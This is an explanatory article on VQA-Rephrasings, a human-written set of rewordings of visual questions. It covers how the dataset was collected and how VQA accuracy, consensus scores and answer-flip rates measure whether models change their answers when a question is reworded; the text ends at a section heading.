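# Human-written rewordings of visual questions and how often they changed VQA models' answers

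## Visual questions and how their answers are marked

In visual question answering (VQA), an artificial intelligence program receives a picture and a written question about it, and returns a short written answer. Researchers had tried restricted versions before 2015; in one, every answer had to be one of 16 basic colours or 894 kinds of object. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) let people ask anything about a photograph, from "How many bikes are there?" to "Does this person have 20/20 vision?" They hoped that such programs would help people with impaired vision. They also wanted a task that a computer could mark without human judges, which is hard to arrange for longer texts such as captions.

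For the next few years researchers mostly compared their programs, called models, by how many questions each one got right. In *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019) instead tested whether a model's answer stayed the same when they reworded a question about the same picture without changing its meaning. Their collection of human rewordings, VQA-Rephrasings, takes its photographs, original questions and marking rule from the older test, so its results are hard to understand without knowing how that test works.

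### One question, two photographs

*A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (Kabir, Haque and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a typical case. The question "What color is the fire hydrant?" is asked about two photographs of different hydrants. The answer is "red" for the first and "black" for the second.

To answer correctly for both photographs, a model has to find the hydrant, recognise that the question is about its colour, and ignore everything else in the picture. Someone who had never seen either photograph would probably guess red, so one of the hydrants is black to make that guess wrong. Agrawal and colleagues had used a nearly identical question as their example of one that common sense can sometimes answer without a picture.

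Pairs like this one distinguish VQA v2, the standard dataset, from the first version. For the first version, Agrawal and colleagues took photographs from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes with several objects in each, and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid jobs. Three workers each wrote one question per photograph, under instructions to stump a "smart robot" with something that any person could easily answer by looking. Ten other workers then answered each question with a brief phrase. Single words made up 89% of the answers, and about 38% of the questions were yes-or-no questions.

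A model could do well on these questions without using the image. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". A model that always answered "yes" would score 87% on questions that began "Do you see a", because people tend to ask about things they can see in the image, such as a clock tower.

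To address this, Goyal and colleagues looked for a second photograph for each question. A worker saw the question, its answer and the 24 photographs most similar to the original, and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten new workers then answered the question for the new photograph. For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable photograph among the 24 (bananas that aren't yellow are hard to find, for example), and for about 9% the most common new answer was the same as the old one. A model that reads the question but never sees the picture, trained on the old dataset, had an accuracy of 48.21% on the old validation questions and 41.40% on the new ones. The accuracy of the winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge, the field's annual competition, dropped from 60.36% to 54.22%.

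VQA, the project that maintains the dataset, dates the full release of v2 to April 2017. It comes in three parts, or splits:

| Split | Photographs | Questions | Questions per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 82,783 | 443,757 | 5.4 |
| Validation | 40,504 | 214,354 | 5.3 |
| Test | 81,434 | 447,793 | 5.5 |
| All | 204,721 | 1,105,904 | 5.4 |

Goyal and colleagues put the test split at 453,000, but only the official figure adds up to the project's total. In this table, a "question" means one wording paired with one photograph, so the two hydrants count as two questions.

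Developers fit a model to the training questions and use the validation questions to check how well it does on new pictures. Agrawal and colleagues divided the test split, which is used for competition, into four parts: one for debugging, one for the scores that papers report, one that decides the annual challenge, and one that the organisers keep back to catch models over-tuned to the rest. Researchers can download the human answers only for the training and validation splits. Those who want to reword questions and mark the results themselves therefore have good reason to start from the validation split, as Shah and colleagues did.

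Test and validation scores are not always directly comparable. Teams often add the validation questions to the training data before they submit to the test server, as Shah and colleagues did for their test figures, so a model's test score may come from more training data than its validation score. For the reworded questions, Shah and colleagues had to train on the training split alone, because a model already trained on the original questions would have had an unfair advantage.

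### The marking rule

With ten human answers to each question, there is often no single right one. Agrawal and colleagues mention a case where "white", "tan" and "off-white" might all be correct. Their solution was to give credit according to how many annotators (the workers who supplied the answers) agree with the model. If *n* annotators gave the same answer as the model, then

accuracy = min(*n* / 3, 1)

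that is, the smaller of *n*/3 and 1. This is the rule as papers usually print it, and on its face an answer that three people gave earns full marks. The official program adds a step. It leaves out one annotator at a time, which gives ten different sets of nine, applies the formula to each set and takes the average. Agrawal and colleagues did this to keep the scores of machines comparable with those of people, since a person who is one of the ten can only be checked against the other nine.

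If one annotator out of ten agrees with the model, nine of the ten sets include that annotator, and each gives a score of 1/3. The remaining set gives 0. The average is (9 × 1/3 + 0) / 10 = 0.3.

Now suppose four agree. Leaving out any one annotator removes at most one of the four, so every set still has at least three who agree, every set gives 1, and the average is 1. The same holds for any larger number. The cases in between come out the same way:

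| Annotators who agree with the model | Printed formula | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 1 |

A model's VQA accuracy on a dataset is the average of these scores over all questions, usually given as a percentage. An accuracy of 65% can include partial credit for answers that only one or two people gave, so it does not mean that the model got 65 questions in 100 right.

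*The Wisdom of MaSSeS* (Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues, 2018) gives a real example in which annotators looked at a photograph of vegetables and answered the question "How is the veggies being cut?" Four annotators said "diced", two said "cubed", two said "squares" and one said "with knife". A model earns 1 for "diced", 0.6 for "cubed" or "squares", and 0.3 for "with knife". The scoring program only compares strings, so it treats "diced" and "cubed" as different answers even though both describe the same vegetables.

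According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, the program processes both the model's answer and the human answers before comparing them. It puts everything in lower case, turns number words into digits, removes "a", "an" and "the", restores missing apostrophes and replaces most other punctuation with spaces. So "Two" and "2" match, but "happy" and "joyful" do not. Agrawal and colleagues decided against softer measures of similarity because these often treat "left" and "right" as similar. That seems a fair reason, since confusing opposites does more damage than rejecting synonyms.

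Jolly and colleagues had several complaints about the rule, two of which matter for studying changed answers. The first is that the rule takes no account of which answer got the most votes. In one of their examples, a model earns the full score of 1 for "yes" although more annotators said "no". If a model said "yes" to one wording of that question and "no" to another, it would contradict itself and earn 1 both times. The second is that even a perfect model cannot reach 100%, because when ten people give ten different answers, the best available score is 0.3. All ten annotators gave the same answer for only about a third of the VQA v2 validation questions. On the first version of the dataset, people marked by the same rule scored 83.30% overall, 95.77% on yes-or-no questions and 72.67% on questions whose answer was neither yes, no nor a number.

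### Answers from a fixed list

The task is open-ended, in that a person may ask anything, but the models of the period chose their answers from a list instead of composing them. *Pythia v0.1* (Jiang, Natarajan and colleagues, 2018), which describes the winning entry in the 2018 challenge, reports that most VQA models of the time turned the question and the image into numbers, combined the two, and sorted the result into one of a set of known answers.

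*Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (Teney, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) describes in detail the design of the model that won the year before. The model looks up each word of the question in a table that gives 300 numbers per word. A recurrent network, which reads the words in order and updates a running summary, condenses them into 512 numbers. The model uses this summary to weight the regions of the image, multiplies the weighted image features by a processed form of the summary, and passes the product to a classifier. The classifier scores each of 3,129 candidate answers between 0 and 1, and the model gives the highest-scoring candidate as its answer.

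Teney and colleagues arrived at the 3,129 answers by keeping every correct answer that appeared more than eight times in the training data. *Rephrasing visual questions by specifying the entropy of the answer distribution* (2020) used the same 3,129 answers with Jiang and colleagues' model, though it gives the cutoff as at least eight times. The exact length of the list matters little. Teney and colleagues scored 63.15% on the validation split with 3,129 answers and 63.14% with 1,656. Their score dropped noticeably only with a much shorter list, to 59.59% with 278 answers. For about 7% of the training questions, the 3,129-answer list contained no correct answer, so the model could not have answered them correctly however they were worded.

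When a model changes its answer, it switches from one entry on the list to another. A new wording changes the model's summary of the question and shifts all 3,129 scores a little, but the same candidate usually stays on top. If "red" scored 0.41 and "orange" 0.40, for example, a small shift would put "orange" first, but it would take a large one if "red" scored 0.95 and nothing else came close. The new answer alone doesn't show how large the shift was.

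Near-ties are partly a result of the training. Teney and colleagues trained their model to predict the human agreement scores rather than a single right answer, so for the vegetables it would learn to give "diced" a 1 and "cubed" a 0.6. This worked better than the stricter alternatives they tried. A model trained this way may give several acceptable answers similar scores, and switching between two of them is a much smaller fault than switching from "red" to "black".

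The survey *Robust Visual Question Answering* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains that later models often write the answer piece by piece. Such a model can change its wording without changing its choice, which makes it harder to tell whether the answer itself has changed. The comparison is simpler when a model picks from a fixed list, because the two answers are either the same entry or not.

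### One wording per question

People phrase the same question in different ways. Shah and colleagues considered people asking a chatbot about a picture and blind people using an assistive device, who cannot be expected to know which phrasing the model handles best. They also worried that if a model answers a question correctly but fails on a plain restatement of it, it may not have understood the original question.

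VQA v2 gives almost no information about how rewording a question affects a model's answer, because each question appears in only one wording. The workers who wrote the questions could see what others had already asked about the same photograph. This was meant to produce variety, so it discouraged them from asking the same thing in different words. Goyal and colleagues added a second photograph for each question but kept the wording the same, whereas a rewording test keeps the photograph and changes the wording.

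Teney and colleagues also counted how often their model earned full marks on both halves of a pair. It did so for 34.66% of pairs, while its ordinary accuracy was 63.15%. Part of the gap arises because ordinary accuracy includes partial credit, but requiring two right answers instead of one also lowers the score. The consensus score that Shah and colleagues used with their rewordings similarly requires a model to be right on several wordings of a question.

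There was also reason to suspect that models relied on phrasing. Agrawal and colleagues found a strong correlation between the first few words of a question and its answer, so they gave one of their models those words as a separate input. A model that has learned to answer "tennis" after "What sport is" gets no such cue from "Which game are these people playing?" Word order mattered little, however. When Teney and colleagues replaced their recurrent network with a plain average of the word vectors, which ignores word order, accuracy fell from 63.15% to 62.53%.

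## Collecting rewordings that keep the meaning

A rewording is useful for this kind of test only if the right answer stays the same, so Shah and colleagues required this of every rewording they collected. People first wrote the rewordings. In a second stage, people compared each rewording with its original and marked the bad ones as invalid.

The rule also saved collecting another 1.2 million answers, ten for each of the 121,512 rewordings. If a rewording has the same answer as its original, the original's ten human answers can be used to score it too. But if a rewording changes the meaning, the scoring program may mark a correct answer to it as wrong.

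Ray, Sikka and colleagues (2019), in *Sunny and Dark Outside?!*, used questions from the same validation split but let the answers to the new questions differ. They told workers to avoid simple word paraphrases and to write questions that take common sense to answer. For a picture of a vegetarian pizza, a related question is whether there is pepperoni on it, and the answer is "no". Questions like this vary much more, but each one needs its own answer, and a model may fail for reasons that have little to do with phrasing, such as not knowing what pepperoni is. Ray and colleagues covered 6,439 images this way.

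### Choosing the questions

Shah and colleagues drew one question at random for each of the 40,504 photographs in the validation split, which came to about 19% of the available questions.

Drawing one question per photograph spreads the test over as many scenes as possible, and a photograph that is hard for a model to interpret affects only one group (an original question and its three rewordings). With 40,504 groups, the standard error of a percentage is at most about 0.25 points. But three rewordings are too few to learn much about any single question. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, instead collected 7,782 human paraphrases for 1,000 text-only reasoning problems, nearly eight for each, to estimate how often a model gets the same problem right when its wording varies.

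The random draw also split up most of VQA v2's pairs, in which the same question is asked about two photographs. When one half of a pair is in the sample, the other half is there only about one time in five. Sampling whole pairs would be better for testing whether a model changes its answer when the photograph changes and keeps it when only the wording does.

### What the writers saw

Each writer saw a question and its expected answer but not the photograph, and had to write three rewordings, each in its own box. Above each box, Shah and colleagues repeated the question, the answer and a reminder to reword the question, not answer it.

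Hiding the photograph keeps writers from adding details from it that the original question doesn't mention. It probably also makes the job faster. But writers sometimes have to guess what a question refers to. One writer turned "Are all the ducks swimming?" into "Are all of the ducks on the water swimming?", which leaves out any ducks on the bank.

Showing writers the answer lets them check that a rewording follows the same-answer rule. It also settles ambiguous questions. For example, "Does this harbor cater to luxury yachts or fishing boats?" could call for a choice or for a "yes", and the expected answer shows which. The answer shown was presumably the most common of the ten, which VQA lists separately in its answer file.

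Writers may put the answer into the question. Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki (2017), in *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection*, measured how often this happens. They had workers on Mechanical Turk paraphrase 20 sentences under 13 versions of the task and collected 200 paraphrases per version. When workers were shown the answers, they wrongly used them in 2.5% of cases, while correctness and variety did not change significantly. At that rate, about 3,000 of the 121,512 rewordings would contain the answer before any checking, which helps explain the repeated reminders.

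It is less clear whether one person should write all three rewordings. People who write several won't repeat themselves, but they may run out of ideas. According to *Genie* (2019), which describes a system for training virtual assistants, people asked for one paraphrase make only the most obvious change, and people asked for three different ones find it hard, so its developers settled on two. Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki found no significant difference in variety between asking for one and asking for two. If one person writes all three, the rewordings also share that person's habits, so they don't show how three different people would ask the question.

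### Instructions and rejections

Shah and colleagues told writers that they could make the question more concise, replace common words with synonyms, change the order, or do anything else they could think of. They also suggested that writers imagine how they would have asked the question themselves and use that as one of their three rewordings. In a note, they asked writers to consider both shorter and longer versions.

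The instructions then gave three invalid rewordings of a single question, "What color are the plastic utensils?", whose answer was "White":

| Invalid rewording | Why it is invalid |
|---|---|
| "Do you think the plastic utensils are white in color?" | The original asks for a colour, but the answer to this is yes or no |
| "Plastic utensils, what color?" | It is not grammatical |
| "What color are the utensils?" | It no longer mentions that the utensils are plastic |

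The first example targets a common mistake. Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki found that two of their prompts accounted for 22% of all incorrect paraphrases. One was a question about which of two courses was easier, which workers turned into a yes-or-no question about one of them. The researchers suggested that examples of what not to do might help.

The third example is less obvious, because the answer might still be "white" unless the picture also had, say, metal forks. An unchanged answer therefore isn't enough to show that a rewording keeps the meaning, especially for yes-or-no questions, where unrelated questions can easily have the same answer. Writers also had to keep the conditions in the original question.

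Shah and colleagues warned writers that they would reject work for any of these reasons:

- the rewording is invalid or ungrammatical;
- the writer answered the question;
- two of the rewordings are identical;
- the writer returned the original unchanged;
- the changes are very minor;
- a box is blank;
- the writer used exactly the same method for each rewording.

A program can catch blank boxes, duplicates and unchanged originals before a worker submits anything. Yaghoub-Zadeh-Fard, Benatallah and colleagues did this when they collected 6,000 paraphrases of requests to chatbots in *A Study of Incorrect Paraphrases in Crowdsourced User Utterances* (2019). Their program ignored capitals and punctuation so that trivial edits wouldn't count as new. Minor changes and repeated methods of rewording are harder to catch, because someone has to read the rewordings and judge them. The second stage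 of the VQA-Rephrasings collection didn't check for either, so a lazy rewording could pass if it was grammatical and kept the meaning.

### The trial of four interfaces

Before the main collection, Shah and colleagues tried four versions of the interface on 50 questions. The versions showed writers valid and invalid examples with explanations, only valid examples, only invalid examples, or no examples. After reading the results, the researchers judged that showing only invalid examples gave the best rewordings, so they used that version.

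The instructions seem to have kept a trace of another version. They still announce two examples of valid rewordings, but no such examples follow.

This is weak evidence for the choice. Shah and colleagues gave no scores for the four versions and didn't define quality. If every version covered all 50 questions, each produced 150 rewordings. At the error rate later found in the main collection, one or two of those would be bad, which is far too few to rank four designs. The trial could only have revealed large differences, or differences in something other than errors, such as variety.

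Other research gives better reasons to be careful with valid examples. Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki varied the examples they showed to workers, then judged by hand whether each paraphrase was correct. They measured variety with PINC, a score that rises as more of the short word sequences in a paraphrase are absent from the original sentence.

| Version of the task | Correct | PINC |
|---|---|---|
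| Two examples, each with new words and new structure | 74% | 68 |
| One example with new words, one with new structure | 89% | 58 |
| Two examples with new words only | 90% | 55 |
| No examples | 84% | 63 |

Workers imitated the examples they saw, so simple examples made their paraphrases more accurate but also closer to the original questions. The result without examples did not differ significantly from the first row (p = 0.07), and the study attributed it to chance differences between workers.

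In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) found the same kind of imitation in 14 language datasets. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one word pattern, and about 60% of the collected items followed it too. In one set of questions about how long events last, every example used "how long", and so did 87.6% of the questions workers wrote. When they collected new items for two datasets without showing workers any examples, the dominant pattern became much less common.

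Invalid examples at least partly avoid this problem because they show writers what to avoid and leave them to find their own phrasing. But the three that Shah and colleagues used all come from one question about colour, so writers saw no invalid rewording of a question whose answer is a number or "yes". Drawing the invalid examples from several types of question would take little extra effort.

### The second stage

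In the second stage, people saw an original question and one of its rewordings. They had to label the rewording invalid if it was ungrammatical or if the two questions had different intents, meaning that a plausible answer to one would differ from a plausible answer to the other. They flagged 1,320 of the 121,512 rewordings, about 1.1%, and Shah and colleagues sent those back to the first stage to be rewritten.

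That rate is surprisingly low. Only 61% of the 6,000 paraphrases that Yaghoub-Zadeh-Fard and colleagues collected were correct. The figures are not directly comparable, because they counted spelling mistakes as errors and their task was different. But even the most accurate version in the table above had an error rate of 10%.

Checkers objected to only 1.1% of the rewordings, either because the writers were unusually good or because the checkers were lenient. Leniency seems to have played some part, since the examples that Shah and colleagues printed include "What does the orange words read?" and "Would turning left considered safe in this picture?", both of which should have failed the grammar rule. The 1.1% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many rewordings were bad before the check.

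*Hallucination-R1* (2026), a project on whether language models stay factually consistent when a question changes, used a stricter check. At least three graduate students judged each of 500 pairs of questions, and the majority decided. They accepted a paraphrase only if it did not add, remove or change any key entity, relation or condition, or the intent behind the question. Having three people judge every rewording in VQA-Rephrasings would have taken about 365,000 judgements. Three judges could instead check a random sample of a few hundred, which would at least give an error rate to report.

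Yaghoub-Zadeh-Fard and colleagues found that cheating was easier to spot when they looked at all three of a worker's paraphrases together. One worker had deleted words from the sentence one after another, and the first result happened to be acceptable, so a checker who saw only that one would have missed the cheating. Mistakes also tend to come from a few people. In the study by Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki, 7% of the workers wrote 25% of the incorrect paraphrases, so a builder who finds one bad rewording should check the rest of that writer's work.

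Sending the flagged rewordings back to the first stage kept exactly three rewordings in every group. Deleting them would have left up to 1,320 groups incomplete, and a score that needs four wordings per group could not have used those groups. But a new rewording can be bad too, so it needs its own check. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a test of what models know about different cultures, instead corrected by hand the 39 reworded templates that a majority of annotators had flagged as unclear or wrong in meaning. Correcting by hand would be much less practical for 1,320 separate questions.

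### Four groups

The finished collection has 162,016 questions, made up of 40,504 originals and three rewordings of each. These are four complete groups:

| | Counting | Activity | Matching | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | How many parking meters do you see? | What is this person doing? | Do the pillows match the bedspread? | Is this a low calorie meal? |
| Rewording 1 | Do you know how many parking meters are there? | What activity is this person participating in? | Does the bedspread match the pillows? | Is this meal healthy? |
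| Rewording 2 | What number of parking meters are seen in the photo. | How would you describe the person's activity? | Is the pattern on pillows and bedspread similar? | Is this a healthy meal? |
| Rewording 3 | What is the quantity of parking meters present? | What activity is the person engaged in? | Are the pillows matching the bedspread? | Does the food look like a low calorie meal? |

None of the rewordings in the counting group begins with "How many", so a model can't rely on that opening as a cue. The food group is weaker because its first two rewordings differ only in word order, which is close to what the rejection policy forbade, and because "healthy" doesn't quite mean "low calorie".

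Questions in the collection average 7.15 words, against 6.32 in VQA v2. If the 7.15 includes the originals, and the originals are typical of VQA v2 in length, the rewordings alone average about 7.4 words. Writers made questions longer even though the instructions asked them to consider shorter ones. If a model does worse on the rewordings, some of the drop may come from length, and a builder can check this by looking only at rewordings as long as their originals.

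Shah and colleagues also found similar proportions of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in the original and reworded questions. They reasonably concluded that writers hadn't merely added adjectives or adverbs to the originals. But the comparison can't show that the rewordings are varied, since exact copies of the questions would have the same proportions. A measure of word overlap such as PINC would be more informative.

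### The file

The collection uses the same file format as the VQA v2 questions, so existing programs can read it with few changes. Each question has an identifier (*question_id*), the identifier of its photograph (*image_id*) and its text. Shah and colleagues added a field called *rephrasing_of*, which holds the identifier of the original question. A program can use this identifier to group the rewordings of each question and to look up the ten human answers in VQA's answer file. The schema on the project's web page has *rephrasring_of* instead, so programmers may want to check the name in the file before writing code.

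VQA's answer file labels every question with an answer type (yes/no, number or other), which should stay the same if a rewording keeps the answer. It also gives a question type based on the question's first few words. Rewordings often change those words, so breaking results down by question type requires working out the type again from the new text.

Anyone collecting rewordings also needs to repeat the clean-up that the original questions went through. VQA ran a spelling corrector over the originals, capitalised the first letter and made every question end with a question mark. One of the parking-meter rewordings ends with a full stop, and the rewording of the harbor question has the spelling "harbour". A model may react to differences like these, and without the same clean-up it is hard to separate that reaction from the effect of the phrasing.

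## Scoring a model over a group of rewordings

A model tested on VQA-Rephrasings gives four answers per group, one to the original question and one to each rewording. The simplest way to score them is to average their VQA accuracy, but the average hides most of the effect of rewording. For example, a model that is right on all four wordings in half of the groups and wrong on all four in the rest averages 50%, and so does a model that is right on two of the four wordings in every group. Rewording never changes whether the first model is right, but it does in every group for the second. Shah and colleagues introduced the consensus score to separate models like these.

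### The consensus score

To compute the score, take a group and list every possible subset of *k* questions from it. A subset passes if the model answers all *k* questions correctly, and an answer counts as correct if its VQA accuracy is above zero. The consensus score CS(*k*) of the group is the share of subsets that pass. In symbols, for a group *Q* of *n* questions,

CS(*k*) = Σ *S*(*Q′*) / C(*n*, *k*)

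The sum runs over all subsets *Q′* of *k* questions. *S*(*Q′*) is 1 if θ(*q*) > 0 for every question *q* in the subset, and 0 otherwise. θ(*q*) is the VQA accuracy of the answer to *q*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions from *n*. A group of four has 4 subsets of one question, 6 pairs, 4 triples and 1 full set. A model's score on the whole collection is the average over the 40,504 groups, usually given as a percentage.

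Suppose a model answers wordings A, B and C correctly and D incorrectly. That is three of four, so CS(1) is 0.75. It gets both wordings right in three of the six pairs (AB, AC and BC), so CS(2) is 0.5. It gets all three right in one of the four triples (ABC), so CS(3) is 0.25. The full set includes D, so CS(4) is 0.

It doesn't matter which wording the model got wrong. A group's score depends only on how many right answers it contains:

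| Right answers in the group | CS(1) | CS(2) | CS(3) | CS(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a model gets 4, 3 and 0 answers right in three groups, CS(1) is (1 + 0.75 + 0) / 3 = 0.583. CS(2) is 0.5, CS(3) is 0.417 and CS(4) is 0.333.

The papers contain two slips in wording that could mislead anyone programming the score. The first concerns *n*, which has to include the original question. Each question has only three rewordings, so CS(4) would otherwise divide by C(3, 4), which is 0. Shah and colleagues describe a group as *n* rephrasings, and *Correlation Information Bottleneck* (2022) describes it as one original and *n* rewordings but still divides by C(*n*, *k*). The second slip is in *Contrast and Classify*, where Kant, Moudgil and colleagues (2020) give the right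 formula but then write that a group scores zero when the model answers at least *k* questions correctly, instead of fewer than *k*.

### Recovering the number of right answers

The four scores together contain more information than they seem to. Write *p*₄ for the share of groups in which all four answers are right, *p*₃ for the share with exactly three right, and so on down to *p*₀. Averaging each column of the table above gives:

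- CS(4) = *p*₄
- CS(3) = *p*₄ + *p*₃/4
- CS(2) = *p*₄ + *p*₃/2 + *p*₂/6
- CS(1) = *p*₄ + 3*p*₃/4 + *p*₂/2 + *p*₁/4

The first equation gives *p*₄ directly. Putting that into the second gives *p*₃, and so on:

| Share of groups with | Formula |
|---|---|
| 4 right | *p*₄ = CS(4) |
| 3 right | *p*₃ = 4(CS(3) − CS(4)) |
| 2 right | *p*₂ = 6(CS(2) − 2CS(3) + CS(4)) |
| 1 right | *p*₁ = 4(CS(1) − 3CS(2) + 3CS(3) − CS(4)) |
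| 0 right | *p*₀ = 1 − 4CS(1) + 6CS(2) − 4CS(3) + CS(4) |

For the three-group example, the formulas return one third each for *p*₄, *p*₃ and *p*₀ and nothing for the rest, as they should.

Kant and colleagues printed all four scores for eleven versions of their model, so a reader can try this on real figures. Their baseline scored 67.58%, 60.04%, 55.53% and 52.36% for *k* = 1 to 4, which gives:

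| Right answers in the group | Share of groups |
|---|---|
| 4 | 52.36% |
| 3 | 12.68% |
| 2 | 8.04% |
| 1 | 6.76% |
| 0 | 20.16% |

With a CS(4) of 52.36%, the model got at least one wording wrong in nearly half of the groups. In about 20% of the groups it was wrong on all four wordings, so rewording made no difference to whether it was right. Its success depended on the wording in the middle three rows, which add up to 27.48% of the groups. A model that often fails on every wording can have the same CS(4) as one that often fails on a single wording, so the inversion is worth doing whenever a paper gives all four scores.

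### A check on published scores

None of the five shares can be negative, so some sets of four scores are impossible. The most useful test comes from *p*₂. Since 6(CS(2) − 2CS(3) + CS(4)) must be at least 0,

CS(2) − CS(3) ≥ CS(3) − CS(4)

The fall from *k* = 2 to *k* = 3 is always at least as large as the fall from *k* = 3 to *k* = 4, because groups with three right answers lose 0.25 at each step, while groups with two right answers lose 0.167 at the first step and nothing at the second. No other group's score changes, as the table of group scores shows.

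No model could score 60%, 50%, 45% and 38% on groups of four, even though each score is lower than the one before. The drops are 10, 5 and 7 points, so the formula gives *p*₂ = 6 × (50 − 90 + 38) = −12%, and *p*₂ can't be negative.

The second test is that *p*₁ must be at least 0, which means the first fall must exceed the second by at least as much as the second exceeds the third. Together, the two tests mean that the falls cannot grow as *k* rises. The baseline of Kant and colleagues passes both tests, with falls of 7.54, 4.51 and 3.17 points.

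Rounding can cause a tiny violation. If a paper rounds its scores to two decimal places of a percentage, each score is off by at most 0.005 points, so the difference between the two falls is off by at most 0.02 points. A larger violation must have another cause, such as a typing error, scores taken from different runs, or a program that computes something other than the published formula. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because many wrong figures also pass.

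The test works with any model and any rule for marking each answer right or wrong, as long as the score then counts subsets of a four-question group.

### What counts as a right answer

An answer counts as right if it matches even one of the ten human answers, because a single match raises its VQA accuracy above zero. For example, multimodal, an open-source Python library for VQA data, computes a score in advance for every answer that at least one annotator gave and scores any other answer 0.

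For the question about how the vegetables were cut, "diced", "cubed", "squares" and "with knife" therefore all count equally. If a model answers "diced" to the original and "with knife" to a rewording, its VQA accuracy drops from 1 to 0.3, but the pair still passes. A model could also answer "yes" to some wordings of a question and "no" to others and still have a CS(4) of 1, if the annotators were divided on the answer.

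Being this lenient is defensible because, when people disagree about the answer, a model that switches between two of their answers hasn't clearly made a mistake. But it also means that one careless annotator is enough to make a bad answer count. A stricter version could require, say, four annotators to agree, and researchers could report it next to the usual one with almost no extra work.

A wrong answer gets no credit even if the model repeats it for every wording. In one example from Shah and colleagues, the right count was 4. Their baseline model answered 2 to both wordings shown, and a version retrained to handle rewording better answered 6 and 2. Unless an annotator gave one of these answers, both models score 0 on that pair, even though only the baseline gave the same answer twice.

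The consensus score measures whether a model is right on every wording, not whether its answers match. Shah and colleagues introduced the score by saying that a consistent model should give the same answer to all rewordings, but their formula never compares two answers. Ma and colleagues more accurately describe the score as detecting answers that change from correct to incorrect when the phrasing changes.

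Exact matching is a bigger problem for models that write their own answers. According to *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, VQA accuracy is too strict for such models and underestimates their performance. Requiring four right answers makes this worse. Suppose a random 5% of a model's good answers use words that no annotator used. CS(1) then falls by 5% of its value, while CS(4) falls by about 19%, because only 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81 of the fully right groups still count as right.

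The paper's remedy is to have a language model rate each answer against the human ones. For a rewording test, it would make sense to always show that judge the original question, whichever wording the tested model received. Otherwise the judge's own sensitivity to phrasing could affect the score.

### Flip rates

A flip rate measures how often the answer itself changes when a question is reworded. Researchers use the term for several quantities, which can differ a lot for the same answers.

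The broadest version of the score counts any change in a model's answer. *Correlation Information Bottleneck* applies it to photographs with a measure called #flips, the share of cases in which the answer changes after someone edits the picture. The same measure works for rewordings. In a group of four wordings, it can cover all six pairs or only the three that include the original. This choice affects the score. If a model answers one rewording differently from the other three wordings, three of the six pairs differ, but only one of the three pairs with the original does.

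Other versions count only changes from right to wrong. Pick two wordings of a question at random, in random order. If the first answer is right, the chance that the second is wrong is

1 − CS(2)/CS(1)

CS(1) is the chance that a model answers a randomly chosen wording correctly, and CS(2) is the chance that it answers both wordings in a random pair correctly. If the first answer in a pair is right, the chance that the second is wrong is therefore 1 − CS(2)/CS(1). This rate is 1 − 0.5/0.583, or one in seven, in the three-group example, and 11.2% for the baseline of Kant and colleagues. It has to be calculated from the scores for the whole collection, because a group with no right answers would give 0/0.

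In *IQ-VQA*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2020) define "robustness" as a model's accuracy on rewordings of questions whose original version it answered correctly. They used this instead of the consensus score to match their measure of consistency, which is accuracy on questions that follow logically from a correctly answered original, such as "Is there 1 sailboat?" after "How many sailboats are there?" They report a robustness of 79.31% for the model of Jiang and colleagues, which they call Pythia. If every answer is simply right or wrong, the remaining 20.69% is a right-to-wrong flip rate.

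With partial credit, that subtraction can give a misleading result. If a model answers "cubed" to the vegetable question and all its rewordings, each answer scores 0.6, and averaging those scores would give a robustness of 60% even though the model never changed its answer. Anyone who reports this measure should say how they treated partial credit.

To compare the measures, suppose a model answers the vegetable question with "diced" and its three rewordings with "cubed", "diced" and "grated". If no annotator said "grated", three of the four answers are right.

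| Measure | Comparisons | Flips | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change, all pairs | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Any change, original against each rewording | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Right to wrong, all pairs | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| Right to wrong, original against each rewording | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The third row has nine comparisons because it pairs each of the three right answers with each of the other three answers in the group. The two right-to-wrong rates are equal in this group but may differ over a whole collection. If a model does better on the original questions than on the rewordings, the rate that starts from the original will usually be higher. That rate can't be calculated from CS(1) to CS(4), because they treat all four wordings alike.

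CS(1) and CS(2) do give a lower bound on the any-change rate, the share of all pairs whose answers differ. Both wordings are scored against the same ten human answers, so a right answer and a wrong answer can't be the same string. The any-change rate must therefore be at least the share of pairs with one right and one wrong answer, which is 2(CS(1) − CS(2)). For the baseline of Kant and colleagues, this lower bound is 15.08%. The true rate is probably higher, because it also includes switches between two acceptable answers and between two wrong ones.

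Flip rates also have a serious weakness, because a poor model can score well on them. A model that answers "yes" to everything has a flip rate of zero on every measure in the table. The right-to-wrong versions test each model on a different set of questions, the ones it got right, and a weak model may look steady only because those questions were easy. It is fairer to compare two models using only the originals that both answered correctly.

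*Evaluating VQA Models' Consistency* tested LLaVA and MM-CoT, two newer models, by rewording questions and reordering the answer choices. Both often gave inconsistent answers despite their high accuracy. A rewording test should report accuracy and flip rate together, because either can mislead on its own.

### How accuracy limits the consensus score

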